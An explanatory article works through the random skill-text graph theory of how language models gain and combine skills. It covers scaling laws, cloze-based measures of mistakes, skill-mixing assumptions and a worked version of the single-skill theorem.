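# The random skill-text graph theory of how language models come to combine skills

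## The puzzle: small drops in loss, large gains in ability

A language model is a computer program that, given the beginning of a text, assigns a probability to every possible next word. Developers make one by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until its predictions fit an enormous collection of human writing. This procedure does not specifically target arithmetic, irony or logic, yet large models can handle all three, and larger ones can handle several in the same sentence. In 2023, Sanjeev Arora, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Anirudh Goyal, a researcher at Google DeepMind, proposed the random skill-text graph theory, a mathematical explanation of how this might happen. The theory starts from the observation that the standard measure of a model's predictions improves slowly, by amounts that look trivial, while the range of things the model can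 do grows a great deal.

### What the loss measures

That standard measure is the cross-entropy loss. At each place in a text, the model's loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next, measured in nats. This loss is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.69 for a probability of 1/2 and 2.08 for a probability of 1/8. The cross-entropy loss is the average of these values over a large body of text. Real models predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but the difference doesn't matter here.

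Chen and Arora (2024), in *Emergent behaviors in LLMs and our current understanding*, a set of Princeton lecture slides, give an example with a glass that falls off a table onto a marble floor. Suppose that seven writers in eight would continue with "shattered" and one in eight with "bounced". A model with a poor grasp of glass and marble has the two probabilities the wrong way round: 1/8 for "shattered", 7/8 for "bounced". Its average loss at this spot is

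7/8 × ln 8 + 1/8 × ln(8/7) ≈ 1.84.

Now take a perfect model, one whose probabilities match the writers' exactly. It still pays something:

7/8 × ln(8/7) + 1/8 × ln 8 ≈ 0.38.

No amount of training removes that 0.38, because the writers themselves differ and nobody can know in advance which of them is holding the pen. It is the entropy of the text at that point, its unavoidable unpredictability. The remaining 1.46 is the excess entropy, and it comes entirely from the model's mistaken idea of what glasses do. (Mathematicians call this gap the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The slides count in base 2, where it comes to slightly over 2 bits.)

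Averaged over a whole body of text, loss also equals entropy plus excess entropy. The entropy depends on how people write, so a better model can reduce only the excess.

### Ten times the scale, half the excess

How fast does the excess shrink? The standard answer comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted a curve to the losses. People call the result the Chinchilla scaling law, after a model that the same team built to test it. A scaling law is a measured regularity, a rule by which loss falls as a power of model size and data. Arora and Goyal write this one as

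L(N, D) = 1.61 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training data. The constant estimates the entropy of language. The N term is the penalty for having a model of limited size, and the D term is the penalty for training it on a limited amount of text. Together the two penalties make up the excess. (Hoffmann and colleagues print the constant as 1.69, so the 1.61 looks like a slip. It makes no difference to the excess.)

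Chinchilla itself had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Here is what the formula gives for that model, for one a tenth of the size on a tenth of the data, and for two larger ones:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Excess entropy | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.49 | 2.10 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.25 | 1.86 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.12 | 1.73 |
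| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 0.06 | 1.67 |

From Chinchilla to the next row, the total loss drops by less than 7 percent, even though the model is ten times the size and trains on ten times the data. Training computation grows with parameters times tokens, so each row needs about a hundred times the computation of the one above. But the excess halves, because multiplying N by ten divides its term by 10^0.34, about 2.2, and multiplying D by ten divides its term by 10^0.28, about 1.9. Both have to grow, since ten times the parameters on the same data would reduce Chinchilla's excess by less than a fifth.

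Halving the excess matters because the average excess limits how often a model can misunderstand the text. An error like the one about the glass adds 1.46 nats, and the excess is never negative at any place in the text. So a model whose excess averages 0.25 can be that wrong at no more than about one place in six. At an average of 0.12, the limit is one in twelve. The theory depends on this kind of reasoning, applied to comprehension questions instead of single words.

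The halving holds up under a corrected version of the original fit, but the size of the excess is less certain. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published chart and found that the original team's fitting program had stopped too early. Their corrected law is 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658. Under it, a tenfold increase from Chinchilla's scale cuts the excess to about 44 percent of what it was, a slightly larger drop than the rule of thumb predicts. For Chinchilla itself, the corrected law gives an excess of 0.16 instead of 0.25, largely because it puts the entropy of language higher. Nobody measures that entropy directly, so its value is the constant that makes the curve fit.

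Extrapolation is a worse problem. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) describes the Chinchilla form as arguably still the most popular, but very different curves of that form can fit the same measurements almost equally well. Mlodozeniec and Frei fitted such curves to four published sets of training runs and extended them to 300 times the largest run. Among curves that fitted at least as well as the standard procedure's choice, estimates of the computing power needed to reach a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. The rule that ten times the scale halves the excess is therefore a decent summary of models that people have trained, but an assumption for much larger ones.

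### What people meant by emergence

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and this became the usual definition. They wrote that performance on such abilities is typically "near-random until a certain critical threshold of scale" and well above random afterwards. Their examples included unscrambling the letters of a word and answering questions in Persian.

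Arithmetic was the favourite example. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) describe how well versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, added three-digit numbers. Every version with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1 percent of the sums right. The version with 13 billion got 8 percent, and the one with 175 billion got 80 percent. Three-digit addition stopped being hard for language models long ago, but people still argue about this sharp rise in accuracy with model size.

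Arora and Goyal use "emergence" in a milder sense, to mean that performance on a broad range of language tasks improves together as models and training data grow. They remark that "slow emergence" would be more accurate, since improvement on most tasks is gradual and can look like a jump because charts plot scale logarithmically. Others attribute much of the suddenness to all-or-nothing scoring, a disputed claim that a later section covers. The theory only has to explain why a modest fall in loss should produce abilities that small models lack and large ones have, whether or not those abilities appear suddenly.

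### Why the average hides the abilities

Nobody can tell from a fall in loss which abilities have improved, because the loss is an average over all tokens. Suppose an ability matters at one token in every ten thousand, and a larger model's loss at those tokens is 0.1 nats instead of 2. The larger model has gone from poor to nearly perfect at those tokens, but this improvement lowers the average loss by only 0.00019 nats. Ganguli and colleagues make the same point by comparison with the weather, where a season's average is easier to predict than a particular day, and they note that any one task is a tiny part of everything a model might have to predict.

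Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, examined Pythia language models of five sizes, training ten copies of each size with different random starting values. One task was to continue a repeated string of numbers. The probability of the right answer stayed very low for much of training and then rose sharply, at a different point in each copy. In some copies of the smaller models, it never rose. All ten copies succeeded at each of the two largest sizes, 160 million and 410 million parameters. Larger models were therefore more likely to gain the ability and gained it earlier, but the size of a small model did not determine whether a given copy would gain it.

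Loss is still related to ability. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) relies on a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models trained on the same data have the same abilities when they reach the same loss, even if their designs and sizes differ. But those abilities are hard to forecast from loss. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) pooled existing data on how task scores change with loss and found that the scores closely followed a simple linear trend in only 39 percent of cases.

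Loss and ability are linked, but when loss falls we don't know where the improvement occurs. Arora and Goyal therefore ask what share of all abilities must have improved, wherever the remaining mistakes fall, rather than which particular abilities did. To answer this, they need some mathematics about networks.

### Skills, passages and random connections

A graph is a set of points with lines joining some of them. In a random graph, chance determines which points are joined. A two-sided, or bipartite, graph has two kinds of points, and every line joins a point of one kind to a point of the other. In Arora and Goyal's graph, one kind is passages of text, each from a paragraph to a few pages long, and the other is skills. A line means that a reader needs that skill to understand that passage.

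Here is a toy version with four skills and six passages. The skills are following a "because", catching irony, dividing numbers and working out whom a pronoun refers to. For each passage, draw two skills out of a hat. Suppose the draws come out like this:

- Passage 1 needs irony and division.
- Passage 2 needs "because" and pronouns.
- Passage 3 needs "because" and irony.
- Passage 4 needs division and pronouns.
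- Passage 5 needs "because" and pronouns.
- Passage 6 needs irony and pronouns.

Now let a model misunderstand two of the six passages, and charge each failure to both of the skills that the passage needs. The damage depends on which two they are:

| Skill | Passages that need it | Failures if the model gets 1 and 4 wrong | Failures if it gets 3 and 4 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Because" | 2, 3, 5 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
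| Irony | 1, 3, 6 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Division | 1, 4 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Pronouns | 2, 4, 5, 6 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

In both cases the model fails a third of the passages. In one it fails completely at division, and in the other its failures are spread fairly evenly over the four skills. The scaling law gives only something like an overall failure rate, which is not enough to distinguish the two cases.

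Luck matters a lot with only six passages. It matters much less with many thousands of skills and vastly more passages, because the draws are random. The passages that need division also need many other skills, so a model that fails a great many of them also spreads failures across those other skills. If it fails only a small share of all passages, there are too few failures to seriously weaken more than a small share of the skills. *New Theory Suggests Chatbots Can Understand Text*, a popular account published in Quanta Magazine in January 2024, introduces random graphs through their sudden transitions. For instance, isolated points abruptly disappear as the chance of a line between two points rises past a certain value. These transitions are famous, but the theory's central theorem uses a less striking property of random graphs, which is that random connections spread things out.

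### The theory in brief

Arora and Goyal released the theory in July 2023 and revised it in November. They take the outcome of training as given, because they judged that following the parameters step by step through training was too hard for the mathematics available. They assume that the loss falls as the scaling law describes, that each passage needs a small random set of skills, and that a model's excess entropy shows up as wrong answers to questions about the passages. The rest of the argument is counting. As the excess falls, the model misunderstands fewer passages, and because the connections between skills and passages are random, it must improve on most skills. The same reasoning applies to pairs of skills, groups of four and so on. The main result, as Arora (2023) put it in *Emergence of Complex Skills in LLMs*, a short talk that December, is that making a model ten times larger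 doubles the number of skills it can competently combine. Since the number of possible combinations soon exceeds what any collection of text could contain, most of the combinations a large model can handle would never have occurred in its training data. The doubling follows from the excess halving with each tenfold increase in scale, so if that halving stopped in future models, the theory would no longer predict the doubling.

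## How the theory represents skills, passages and mistakes

The toy graph used arbitrarily chosen skills and assumed two failures without explaining them. Applying the theory to real models requires a rule for which skills a passage requires and a rule for converting a measured loss into a number of misunderstood passages. Arora and Goyal (2023) assume both rules in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*. Their assumptions are general enough that nobody has to list the skills or look inside the model.

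### How a passage gets its skills

The theory starts with a fixed set of skills, S. Each skill s has a background frequency, μ₁(s). Scholars have named thousands of language skills, and Arora and Goyal expect that large models have discovered many more that have no name. The set can be enormous, as long as it is much smaller than the number of passages. An imaginary process that they call "nature" then produces every passage in three steps:

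1. Nature draws k skills according to μ₁, each draw independent of the others.
2. An unknown procedure called GEN writes a passage t that a reader can understand only by using those k skills. It also gives the passage a weight, μ₂(t), which determines how much the passage counts in averages.
3. Another unknown procedure, CLOZE, adds multiple-choice questions that test whether a reader has understood the passage.

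All passages have the same length and need the same number of skills, k. Arora and Goyal note that letting k vary would be natural, but they keep it fixed. Because each passage's skills are drawn independently, the same skill can be drawn twice. With 10,000 equally common skills and k = 5, this happens in only about one passage in a thousand, so they ignore it.

Arora and Goyal illustrate why one passage can need several skills with a sentence that the computer scientist Terry Winograd made famous in 1971: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Grammar allows "they" to mean either group. Working out whom a pronoun refers to is the obvious skill here, but it is useless on its own. The reader also has to see that "because" introduces a reason, and to know that councils issue permits, that demonstrations can turn violent and that councilmen want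 to avoid violence. Another passage with an ambiguous pronoun might be about a divorce or a chess match and need quite different knowledge. Arora and Goyal treat the accompanying skills as random because they vary in this way.

World knowledge counts as a skill in this example. *Skill Neologisms* (Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2026) builds on the same framework but defines skills as procedures, such as arithmetic or logical reasoning, and excludes facts. The mathematics is the same either way. But understanding the councilmen sentence takes at least five skills if facts count and perhaps two if they don't, and this number, k, matters a good deal to the theorem.

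In a *skill graph*, a line between skill s and passage t now means that answering t's cloze questions requires s. A *degree-k skill cluster* is a skill graph that the three steps produce. A *text corpus* consists of several clusters, such as newspapers, mathematics and computer code. The clusters share the set of skills S but no passages.

The theory doesn't require anyone to draw an actual skill graph, but Arda, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built something close to one in *SkillEval*. They asked the language model GPT-4o-mini to name the skills needed for each of 9,523 test questions. It named 2.9 per question on average, in 13,276 different phrasings, which the team merged into 100 skills. Three human annotators judged a sample of 780 links between questions and skills, and a majority accepted 652 of them. This gives some support to the idea that a text needs a handful of nameable skills.

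The lists were not very stable, though. On the mathematics and science questions, the team also gave GPT-4o-mini a worked solution before it named the skills. The overlap between these lists and those it made from the question alone was only 0.37, on a scale where 1 means identical wording, compared with 0.73 between two runs without the solution. Another model compared the two kinds of list and, where its choices were consistent, picked each about half the time. A question apparently has several reasonable skill lists, depending on how one solves it, whereas the theory assumes that each passage has only one.

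### Competence, and the charge for a wrong answer

A test of a model on a skill s uses passages that combine s with k − 1 other skills drawn at random. GEN and CLOZE turn each set of k skills into a passage with questions. The model's *competence* on s is one minus its error rate on these passages. Competence on a k'-tuple, a combination of k' skills, is defined the same way, except that those k' skills are fixed and the remaining k − k' are drawn at random. For example, with k = 5, each passage that tests the pair "pronouns and causality" also contains three randomly drawn skills.

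The formal definition sets the error rate equal to the expected prediction loss and places it between 0 and 1, but cross-entropy loss has no upper limit. The theorem relies on counting passages, so the workable meaning of "error rate" is the share of a skill's passages on which the model makes a mistake.

If the model gets the councilmen question wrong, the mistake counts against every skill in the passage, as in the toy graph, and against every combination of those skills. The theory doesn't identify whether the pronoun, the word "because" or the facts about permits caused the mistake. Chen and Arora use the same sentence as an illustration and suppose that it needs five skills. It then belongs to the tests for 5 single skills, 10 pairs, 10 triples, 5 groups of four and 1 group of five, so one wrong answer counts as a failure in 31 tests.

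This accounting deliberately overstates how often each skill goes wrong. If each of a passage's five skills goes wrong 2 percent of the time, independently of the rest, something goes wrong in 9.6 percent of such passages, and the theory counts the full 9.6 percent against each skill. Arora and Goyal therefore describe their competence figures as lower bounds on what a model can do. Accepting this overstatement lets them avoid defining skills or what it means to combine them, which nobody knows how to formalise.

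A passage without a mistake counts in favour of all its skills, just as a mistake counts against all of them. This is justified only if the questions test every one of those skills, which the theory assumes when it defines a line between a skill and a passage in the graph. Some skills are hard to test with multiple-choice questions. Arora and Goyal mention irony, because an option that states the ironic meaning gives it away. Competence also refers only to passages that would occur naturally, so it doesn't measure performance on unusual kinds of text.

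### From loss to mistakes

Teachers have long used cloze questions to track children's language development. For Winograd's sentence, the question would be "Who feared violence?", with the councilmen and the demonstrators as the two options. A person is certain of the answer, so the entropy is zero. A model that splits its probability evenly has a loss of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, all of it excess entropy. The model has to predict only the answer, not the wording of the question, and it never saw such questions in training.

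Ordinary text has no questions attached, so the theory must assume a relationship between the loss that developers measure and the loss on the imaginary cloze questions. Under Arora and Goyal's *Cloze Sufficiency Assumption*, the model's cloze loss, averaged over passages, is within a small factor, such as 1.1, of its excess entropy on ordinary next-word prediction. Delta denotes the average cloze loss per passage.

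In this theory, a model makes a mistake on a passage if its total loss on that passage's questions is at least 1/2. If there is one question, this means giving the right answer a probability below about 61 percent. A model that gives each of two options a 50 percent chance therefore makes a mistake even if it picks the right one. Losses on several questions add up, so a model that gives the right answer 85 percent probability on each of four questions also makes a mistake, with a total loss of 0.65.

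Let theta be the share of passages with a mistake. By Markov's inequality, theta is at most twice delta. For example, if 1,000 passages have an average loss of 0.1, their total loss is 100. Each mistake adds at least 0.5 to that total, so there can be at most 200 mistakes. The real number is usually lower, because it reaches 200 only if every passage with a mistake has a loss of exactly 0.5 and all the others have a loss of zero, and a confident wrong answer can easily have a loss of 2.

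The counting is sound, so the theory depends mainly on the Cloze Sufficiency Assumption. Arora and Goyal make this assumption easier to accept by letting the CLOZE questions depend on the model being tested. But a small model and a large one may then answer different questions, which makes it less clear what comparing their competence means. The assumption is also hard to test on natural text because nobody can measure the excess directly. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Coverage Principle* that the excess depends on the true probabilities behind the data, which are unknown.

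The indirect evidence is mixed. Arora and Goyal cite Mengzhou Xia and colleagues, who found that a model's loss correlates well with its performance on tasks it learns from a few examples, whatever the model's size. They add that two models with the same loss can still differ somewhat. Chen and colleagues trained models on a graph-reasoning task and found that results could get worse as loss fell. They measured whether at least one of many attempts succeeded, which is a more forgiving test than a cloze question.

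### A proportional link or a square root?

Arora and Goyal offer one theorem in support of the assumption. They state in Theorem 3 that if a model's excess entropy at some place in a text is x, then there is a two-option question about that place that the model answers wrongly with probability at most √(2x).

The proof constructs the question from a list of every possible next word to which people give a higher probability than the model does. The question is whether the next word is on the list. No other way of dividing the vocabulary in two would produce a bigger difference between the probabilities that people and the model give to "yes". This difference is called the variation distance, and by Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, it is at most √(x/2), where x is the excess. This limit is half of what the theorem allows. In the example of the glass that falls on the marble floor, the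 list contains only "shattered", to which people give probability 7/8 and the model 1/8. The difference is 0.75, and Pinsker's limit for the excess of 1.46 is 0.85.

Taken literally, the theorem is almost empty, because any sufficiently easy question has a low error rate. The proof gives it content by choosing the most revealing question of its kind. Even so, the proof relates mistakes to the square root of the excess, while the theory assumes that they are proportional to the excess itself. If mistakes are proportional to the excess, they halve with each tenfold increase in scale, as the excess does. If they follow its square root, each tenfold increase reduces them only to 71 percent of their previous level, so halving them takes two such increases, or about 10,000 times the computation instead of 100 times. The number of skills that a model can combine would then double with every second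 tenfold increase, and going from single skills to groups of four would take four increases instead of the two that the theory predicts.

The square root comes from questions on which people themselves disagree. If people are split 50–50 and the model says 55–45, the excess is only 0.005, and a gap a tenth as large produces an excess a hundredth as large. Many small disagreements can therefore add up to only a small excess. If a question has one certain answer and the model gives it probability q, the excess is −ln q, which is never smaller than the error probability 1 − q. For these questions the error rate is at most the excess, and no square root appears. Arora and Goyal want cloze questions that a person can answer perfectly, so proportionality is a reasonable assumption for the questions they have in mind, although Theorem 3 does not establish it.

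The harder step is linking next-word prediction to meaning. The question "Who feared violence?" is about meaning rather than the next word, and no inequality limits how badly a model with a low next-word loss can do on it. Arora and Goyal argue that a model which misreads "they" will often mispredict the neighbouring text. It will do so if the article goes on to describe the councilmen's worries, but if the article moves on to the weather, the misunderstanding won't affect the loss.

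### Theta for Chinchilla

For Chinchilla, the scaling law as Arora and Goyal write it gives an excess of about 0.25 nats per token. Under these rules, if delta equals this excess, theta is at most 0.49, so the model may have misunderstood up to about half of all passages. The allowed factor of 1.1 means the limit could be anywhere between 0.45 and 0.54.

Other choices change it further. Chen and Arora count an answer as a mistake once the loss reaches ln(3/2), about 0.41, which corresponds to a probability of two-thirds for the right answer. Under the corrected scaling law that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted, Chinchilla's excess loss is only 0.16.

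| Upper limit on theta for Chinchilla | Mistake from a loss of 0.5 | Mistake from a loss of 0.41 |
|---|---|---|
| Law as Arora and Goyal write it | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Corrected law | 0.31 | 0.39 |

Even the corrected figure is uncertain, because Besiroglu and colleagues report a standard error of 0.03 for the entropy of language. An error of that size changes theta by 0.06 if the measured loss is held fixed.

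These values are high for the theory. Its analysis applies only when theta is below 1, which under the original law happens at around 7 billion parameters and 140 billion tokens. At 0.49, the theorem for single skills guarantees very little. Arora and Goyal draw curves for thetas of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. Even 0.2 requires an excess of 0.1, and the law predicts a higher excess than that for a model ten times Chinchilla's size trained on ten times the data. Chen and Arora's slides give an excess below 0.1 for models above a billion parameters and 64 billion tokens, but the formula gives 0.74 at that size.

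### Loss per token and loss per passage

A deeper problem with the figure of 0.49 is that the scaling law gives the excess loss per token, while theta depends on the loss per passage. A 500-token passage at Chinchilla's excess contains about 123 nats of excess loss. If all of it showed up in the cloze questions, the limit on theta would be 247, which is uninformative because theta is a share of passages and can't exceed 1. The 0.49 figure assumes that all the questions about a passage together contribute only as much excess loss as one average token.

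Much of the excess may well have nothing to do with comprehension, since a model can misjudge how often a writer prefers "big" to "large" and still understand every word. But Arora and Goyal give no reason why the part that reflects misunderstanding should equal the excess for a single token, whatever the passage's length. Their method of handling combinations joins several passages into one longer passage and adds up the cloze losses. Joining two passages doubles the cloze loss but leaves the excess per token unchanged, so the two can be equal for at most one passage length.

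Arora and Goyal remark that the constants in the scaling law also depend on how text is divided into tokens. If a token averages four letters, measuring the loss per letter instead of per token lowers Chinchilla's excess to 0.06 and its theta to 0.12, even though the model and the text are unchanged.

So the scaling law doesn't determine the level of theta, but it can still determine how fast theta falls. If cloze loss is a fixed multiple of the excess per token, halving the excess halves the limit on theta, whatever the multiple is. The claim that ten times the scale doubles the number of skills needs only this weaker assumption. Statements about what a particular model can do also need the value of the multiple, which nobody has measured.

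Chen and colleagues studied the same mismatch directly. They proved a limit on how often a model gives a response a probability at least N times lower than the true one. They derived this limit from the average excess over the whole response, by reasoning much like the step from delta to theta. In their graph-reasoning experiments, the total excess grew in proportion to the length of the response, so the limit became steadily looser, but the actual share of badly predicted responses did not grow. That is encouraging for Arora and Goyal's picture, because a large total excess doesn't have to bring many serious failures. But it also means that the average loss is a poor guide to the number of serious failures.

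### Do skills occur together at random?

Chen and Arora call the independence of the draws in step 1 the *Mixing Assumption*. Under this assumption, understanding any random place in a text requires k random skills. Skills may differ in frequency, so pronouns can come up often and tensor calculus rarely. But the assumption rules out correlations between skills. For example, a passage that requires knowledge of permits must be no more likely than other passages to require knowledge of city councils.

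Winograd's sentence is an awkward example for the assumption that skills occur independently, because councils, permits and demonstrations often appear together in local news. With 10,000 equally common skills and five per passage, independence implies that any given pair appears together in about one passage in five million, but some pairs surely do so more often.

The theorem depends on the random draws that mix skills across passages, because nothing else rules out a model that fails at an entire subject. If a tenth of all passages were mathematical and used skills that occur nowhere else, a model could misunderstand every one of them, and have no mathematical competence, with a theta of only 0.1.

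Research from 2025 and 2026 has found strong connections between the abilities of language models, which might seem to be evidence against independence. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks and found that a single factor explained 75 percent of the variation. An earlier analysis by Ilić and Gignac put that share at 65.6 percent and could not find an acceptable way to divide the tests among separate abilities, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). With 32 benchmarks, *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) needed five components to explain about 97 percent of the variation.

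Arda and colleagues looked at individual skills in 3,811 models. Of the 55 models that had mastered the combinatorics of dice rolls, 52 had also mastered divisibility rules for factorials. They found 1,031 such strong, lopsided associations between pairs of skills, but never more than 51 when they shuffled the results among the models. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) followed 91 simple and composite tasks through the training of models from four families. The models became able to do the tasks in much the same order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, and composite tasks mostly came after their parts.

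None of this contradicts the Mixing Assumption, which concerns the skills that passages need rather than the skills that models have. Arora and Goyal allow the model's mistakes to fall on any passages in any pattern, so abilities can be correlated to any degree. If the theory is right, we should even expect a dominant general factor, because random mixing makes competence on most skills rise together as the loss falls. The shuffling test can't separate the two explanations, since shuffling also removes the difference between generally strong and generally weak models.

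Evidence against random mixing has to come from the texts. Arda and colleagues' data, collected for another purpose, contain some. About three-fifths of their questions come from BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Of their 100 skills, 64 occur in at least ten questions. If every question drew its skills from one common pool, practically all of those 64 would appear in BBH, but only 42 skills do. The skills clearly come in groups, although ordinary prose is probably better mixed than these exam questions, which people wrote to test particular things.

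There is little evidence on whether skills occur independently in ordinary text. *Skill-Mix* (2023) tested independence only for pairs of skills, after removing hard-to-combine skills from its list. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician then at Microsoft Research who had no part in the work, told Quanta Magazine that the theory's assumptions "are not crazy by any means". That seems fair for grammar and common sense, which almost any subject requires, but much less so for specialist knowledge.

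Arora and Goyal respond by grouping text into clusters. Everyday prose can be one cluster and finance, science and mathematics others, and a skill may appear in several. Skills then have to mix at random only within each cluster. Within mathematics, though, a passage about long division would still have to be no more likely than one about circles to require knowledge of remainders. *A Mathematical Theory for Learning Semantic Languages by Abstract Learners* (2024) develops a related idea with several classes of skills and texts, where the connections within each pair of classes are also independent and uniform.

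One can make the clusters smaller until independence becomes believable, but each division weakens the guarantee. The scaling law describes the overall loss, and Arora and Goyal say their theory can't predict how fast the loss falls within a cluster. The overall loss only loosely limits the mistakes in any one cluster. If a cluster makes up a share w of the text, the share of its passages with mistakes can be as high as theta divided by w. If mathematics is 5 percent of a corpus, theta has to fall below 0.05 before the overall loss rules out a model that misunderstands every mathematical passage.

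## The theorem for single skills

Within one cluster, skills mix at random, so a model with a small theta should not fail at a whole subject. Arora and Goyal prove a limited version of this, that most skills must have error rates no more than a few times theta. Their basic result, Theorem 8, covers a single cluster in which all skills are equally common and all passages have equal weight. It restates Lemma 15, a result about random graphs that they prove in an appendix.

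To illustrate the proof, suppose a cluster has 10,000 skills and a million passages, and each passage needs eight skills, so k = 8. The graph then has eight million links, or about 800 per skill. If a model makes a mistake on 100,000 of the passages, theta is 0.1. Those passages have 800,000 links to skills, so each skill is linked to an average of 80 failures.

### Failures that follow a pattern

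If somebody had picked the 100,000 failed passages before nature drew the skills, there would be little to prove. Their 800,000 links would go to skills at random, so nearly every skill would have between 50 and 110 failures and an error rate close to 10 percent.

But a model's failures can depend on which passages need which skills, because the model trained on text from the same cluster, so we can't treat them as fixed in advance. A model that never learned division, for example, will fail more often on passages that need it. Arora and Goyal call the set of failed passages Y and let it depend on the graph in any way, because nobody understands training well enough to rule anything out. Their theorem therefore has to hold for every set of that size at once, including the 100,000 passages an adversary would choose to do the most damage after studying the finished graph.

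The guarantee has two adjustable numbers. Alpha (α) is the share of skills that it exempts, and beta (β) is how many times theta (θ) the error rate of the remaining skills may reach. For suitable values of the two, almost every random graph has this property: whichever share θ of the passages the model fails, at least a share 1 − α of the skills have an error rate of at most βθ. (As printed, Theorem 8 applies to every Y with "at least" a share θ of the passages. That must be a slip, since Y could then be the whole corpus. Lemma 15 has a share of exactly θ.)

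### Counting the ways to fail

With a fifth of the skills exempt and a limit of 31 percent, α = 0.2 and β = 3.1. If the guarantee failed, at least 2,000 skills would each have more than 248 failures among their 800 or so passages. A set Z of 2,000 such skills would have more than 496,000 of the 800,000 links from failed passages, or more than 62 percent, although Z contains only 20 percent of the skills. In general, a violation gives Z a share of at least αβ of the links from Y. Arora and Goyal call such a pair (Y, Z) *bad*, and the guarantee holds in any graph without bad pairs.

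Now fix one Y and one Z, and only then let nature draw the links. Each of the 800,000 links lands in Z with probability 0.2, independently of the others, so we would expect about 160,000 of them there. To find the chance of 62 percent, write n for the number of links and q for αβ. There are "n choose qn" ways to pick the links that land in Z, and each way has probability α^(qn) × (1 − α)^((1 − q)n). Stirling's approximation, a standard formula for factorials, gives the number of ways to choose a share t of N things as about 2^(H(t)N), where

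H(t) = −t log₂ t − (1 − t) log₂(1 − t)

is the binary entropy, in bits. Multiplying the number of ways by the probability of each gives about 2^(−n·D(q ‖ α)), where

D(q ‖ α) = q log₂(q/α) + (1 − q) log₂((1 − q)/(1 − α)).

This is the relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, for an event with two outcomes. The same divergence measures a model's excess loss. D(0.62 ‖ 0.2) is 0.604 bits, so the chance that this particular pair is bad is about 2^(−483,100).

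That chance is tiny, but the adversary has a huge number of sets to choose from. H(0.1) is 0.469, so there are about 2^469,000 ways to pick 100,000 passages out of a million. There are about 2^7,200 ways to pick 2,000 skills out of 10,000. The chance that at least one of many events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances (the union bound). Here the sum is about 2^(469,000 + 7,200 − 483,100), or 2^(−6,900). So almost no graph of this kind contains a bad pair, and the limit of 31 percent holds whatever the adversary does.

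The margin is small. With a limit of 30 percent, the chance for a single pair rises to about 2^(−440,800), which is no longer small enough to offset the number of pairs, so the argument fails.

For a general graph with N₁ passages and N₂ skills, the exponent in the union bound is roughly

N₁ × [H(θ) − kθ·D(αβ ‖ α)] + N₂ × H(α).

The theory assumes far fewer skills than passages, so the last term hardly counts. In the example it is 7,200 against 469,000. The rest is negative if

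D(αβ ‖ α) > H(θ)/(kθ),

and this is the condition in Lemma 15, which Arora and Goyal print multiplied out. The left side measures how unlikely it is that a share α of the skills attracts a share αβ of the failures. The right side is the adversary's freedom of choice, spread over the links that each choice involves.

### What the limits come to

Arora and Goyal show their results as curves and print almost no numbers. The figures in this section come from separate calculations that solve the condition numerically. For θ = 0.1 and k = 8, the right side of the condition is 0.469/0.8 = 0.586. With α = 0.2, the relative entropy reaches that value when αβ is 0.613, so β is 3.07 and the limit βθ is 31 percent. At least 80 percent of the skills therefore have an error rate of at most 31 percent.

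If theta halves to 0.05, the right side rises to 0.716, β becomes 3.30 and the limit falls to 16.5 percent. That agrees with Arora and Goyal's example reading of their chart, where 80 percent of skills have an error rate of at most 16 percent. The limit doesn't quite halve, because the adversary has relatively more freedom in choosing a small set than a large one.

Theta could be as high as 0.49 for Chinchilla under the original scaling law. At that value, the limit is 114 percent, so the theorem guarantees nothing about 80 percent of the skills. Exempting 30 percent of the skills instead of 20 lowers the limit only to 96 percent. The theorem as stated is therefore useless for a model of that quality, at least if passages need only eight skills.

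### How much the randomness adds

Less of this comes from the random graph than one might think. Every passage has exactly k links, so a share θ of the passages always has a share θ of the links. In the toy graph of the first section, both choices of two failed passages produced four failures, an average of one per skill. Here too, the average doesn't depend on which passages the adversary chooses. It is always 80 failures per skill, and with about 800 passages per skill, the average error rate is 10 percent.

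Arora and Goyal warn against reasoning of this kind. They print an equation in which k times the average failure over passages equals the average failure rate over skills, and they mark it "Incorrect!" because the failed set may be correlated with the graph. The printed equation is wrong, since with k = 8 a theta of 0.1 would give an average error rate of 80 percent. But without the factor k, it holds for every failed set Y, as long as each skill occurs in about the same number of passages. Correlation between the failures and the graph changes how the failures are spread over the skills, but not their average. Quanta Magazine's account of the single-skill result uses only this counting argument, that fewer failed texts mean fewer links from skills to failed texts.

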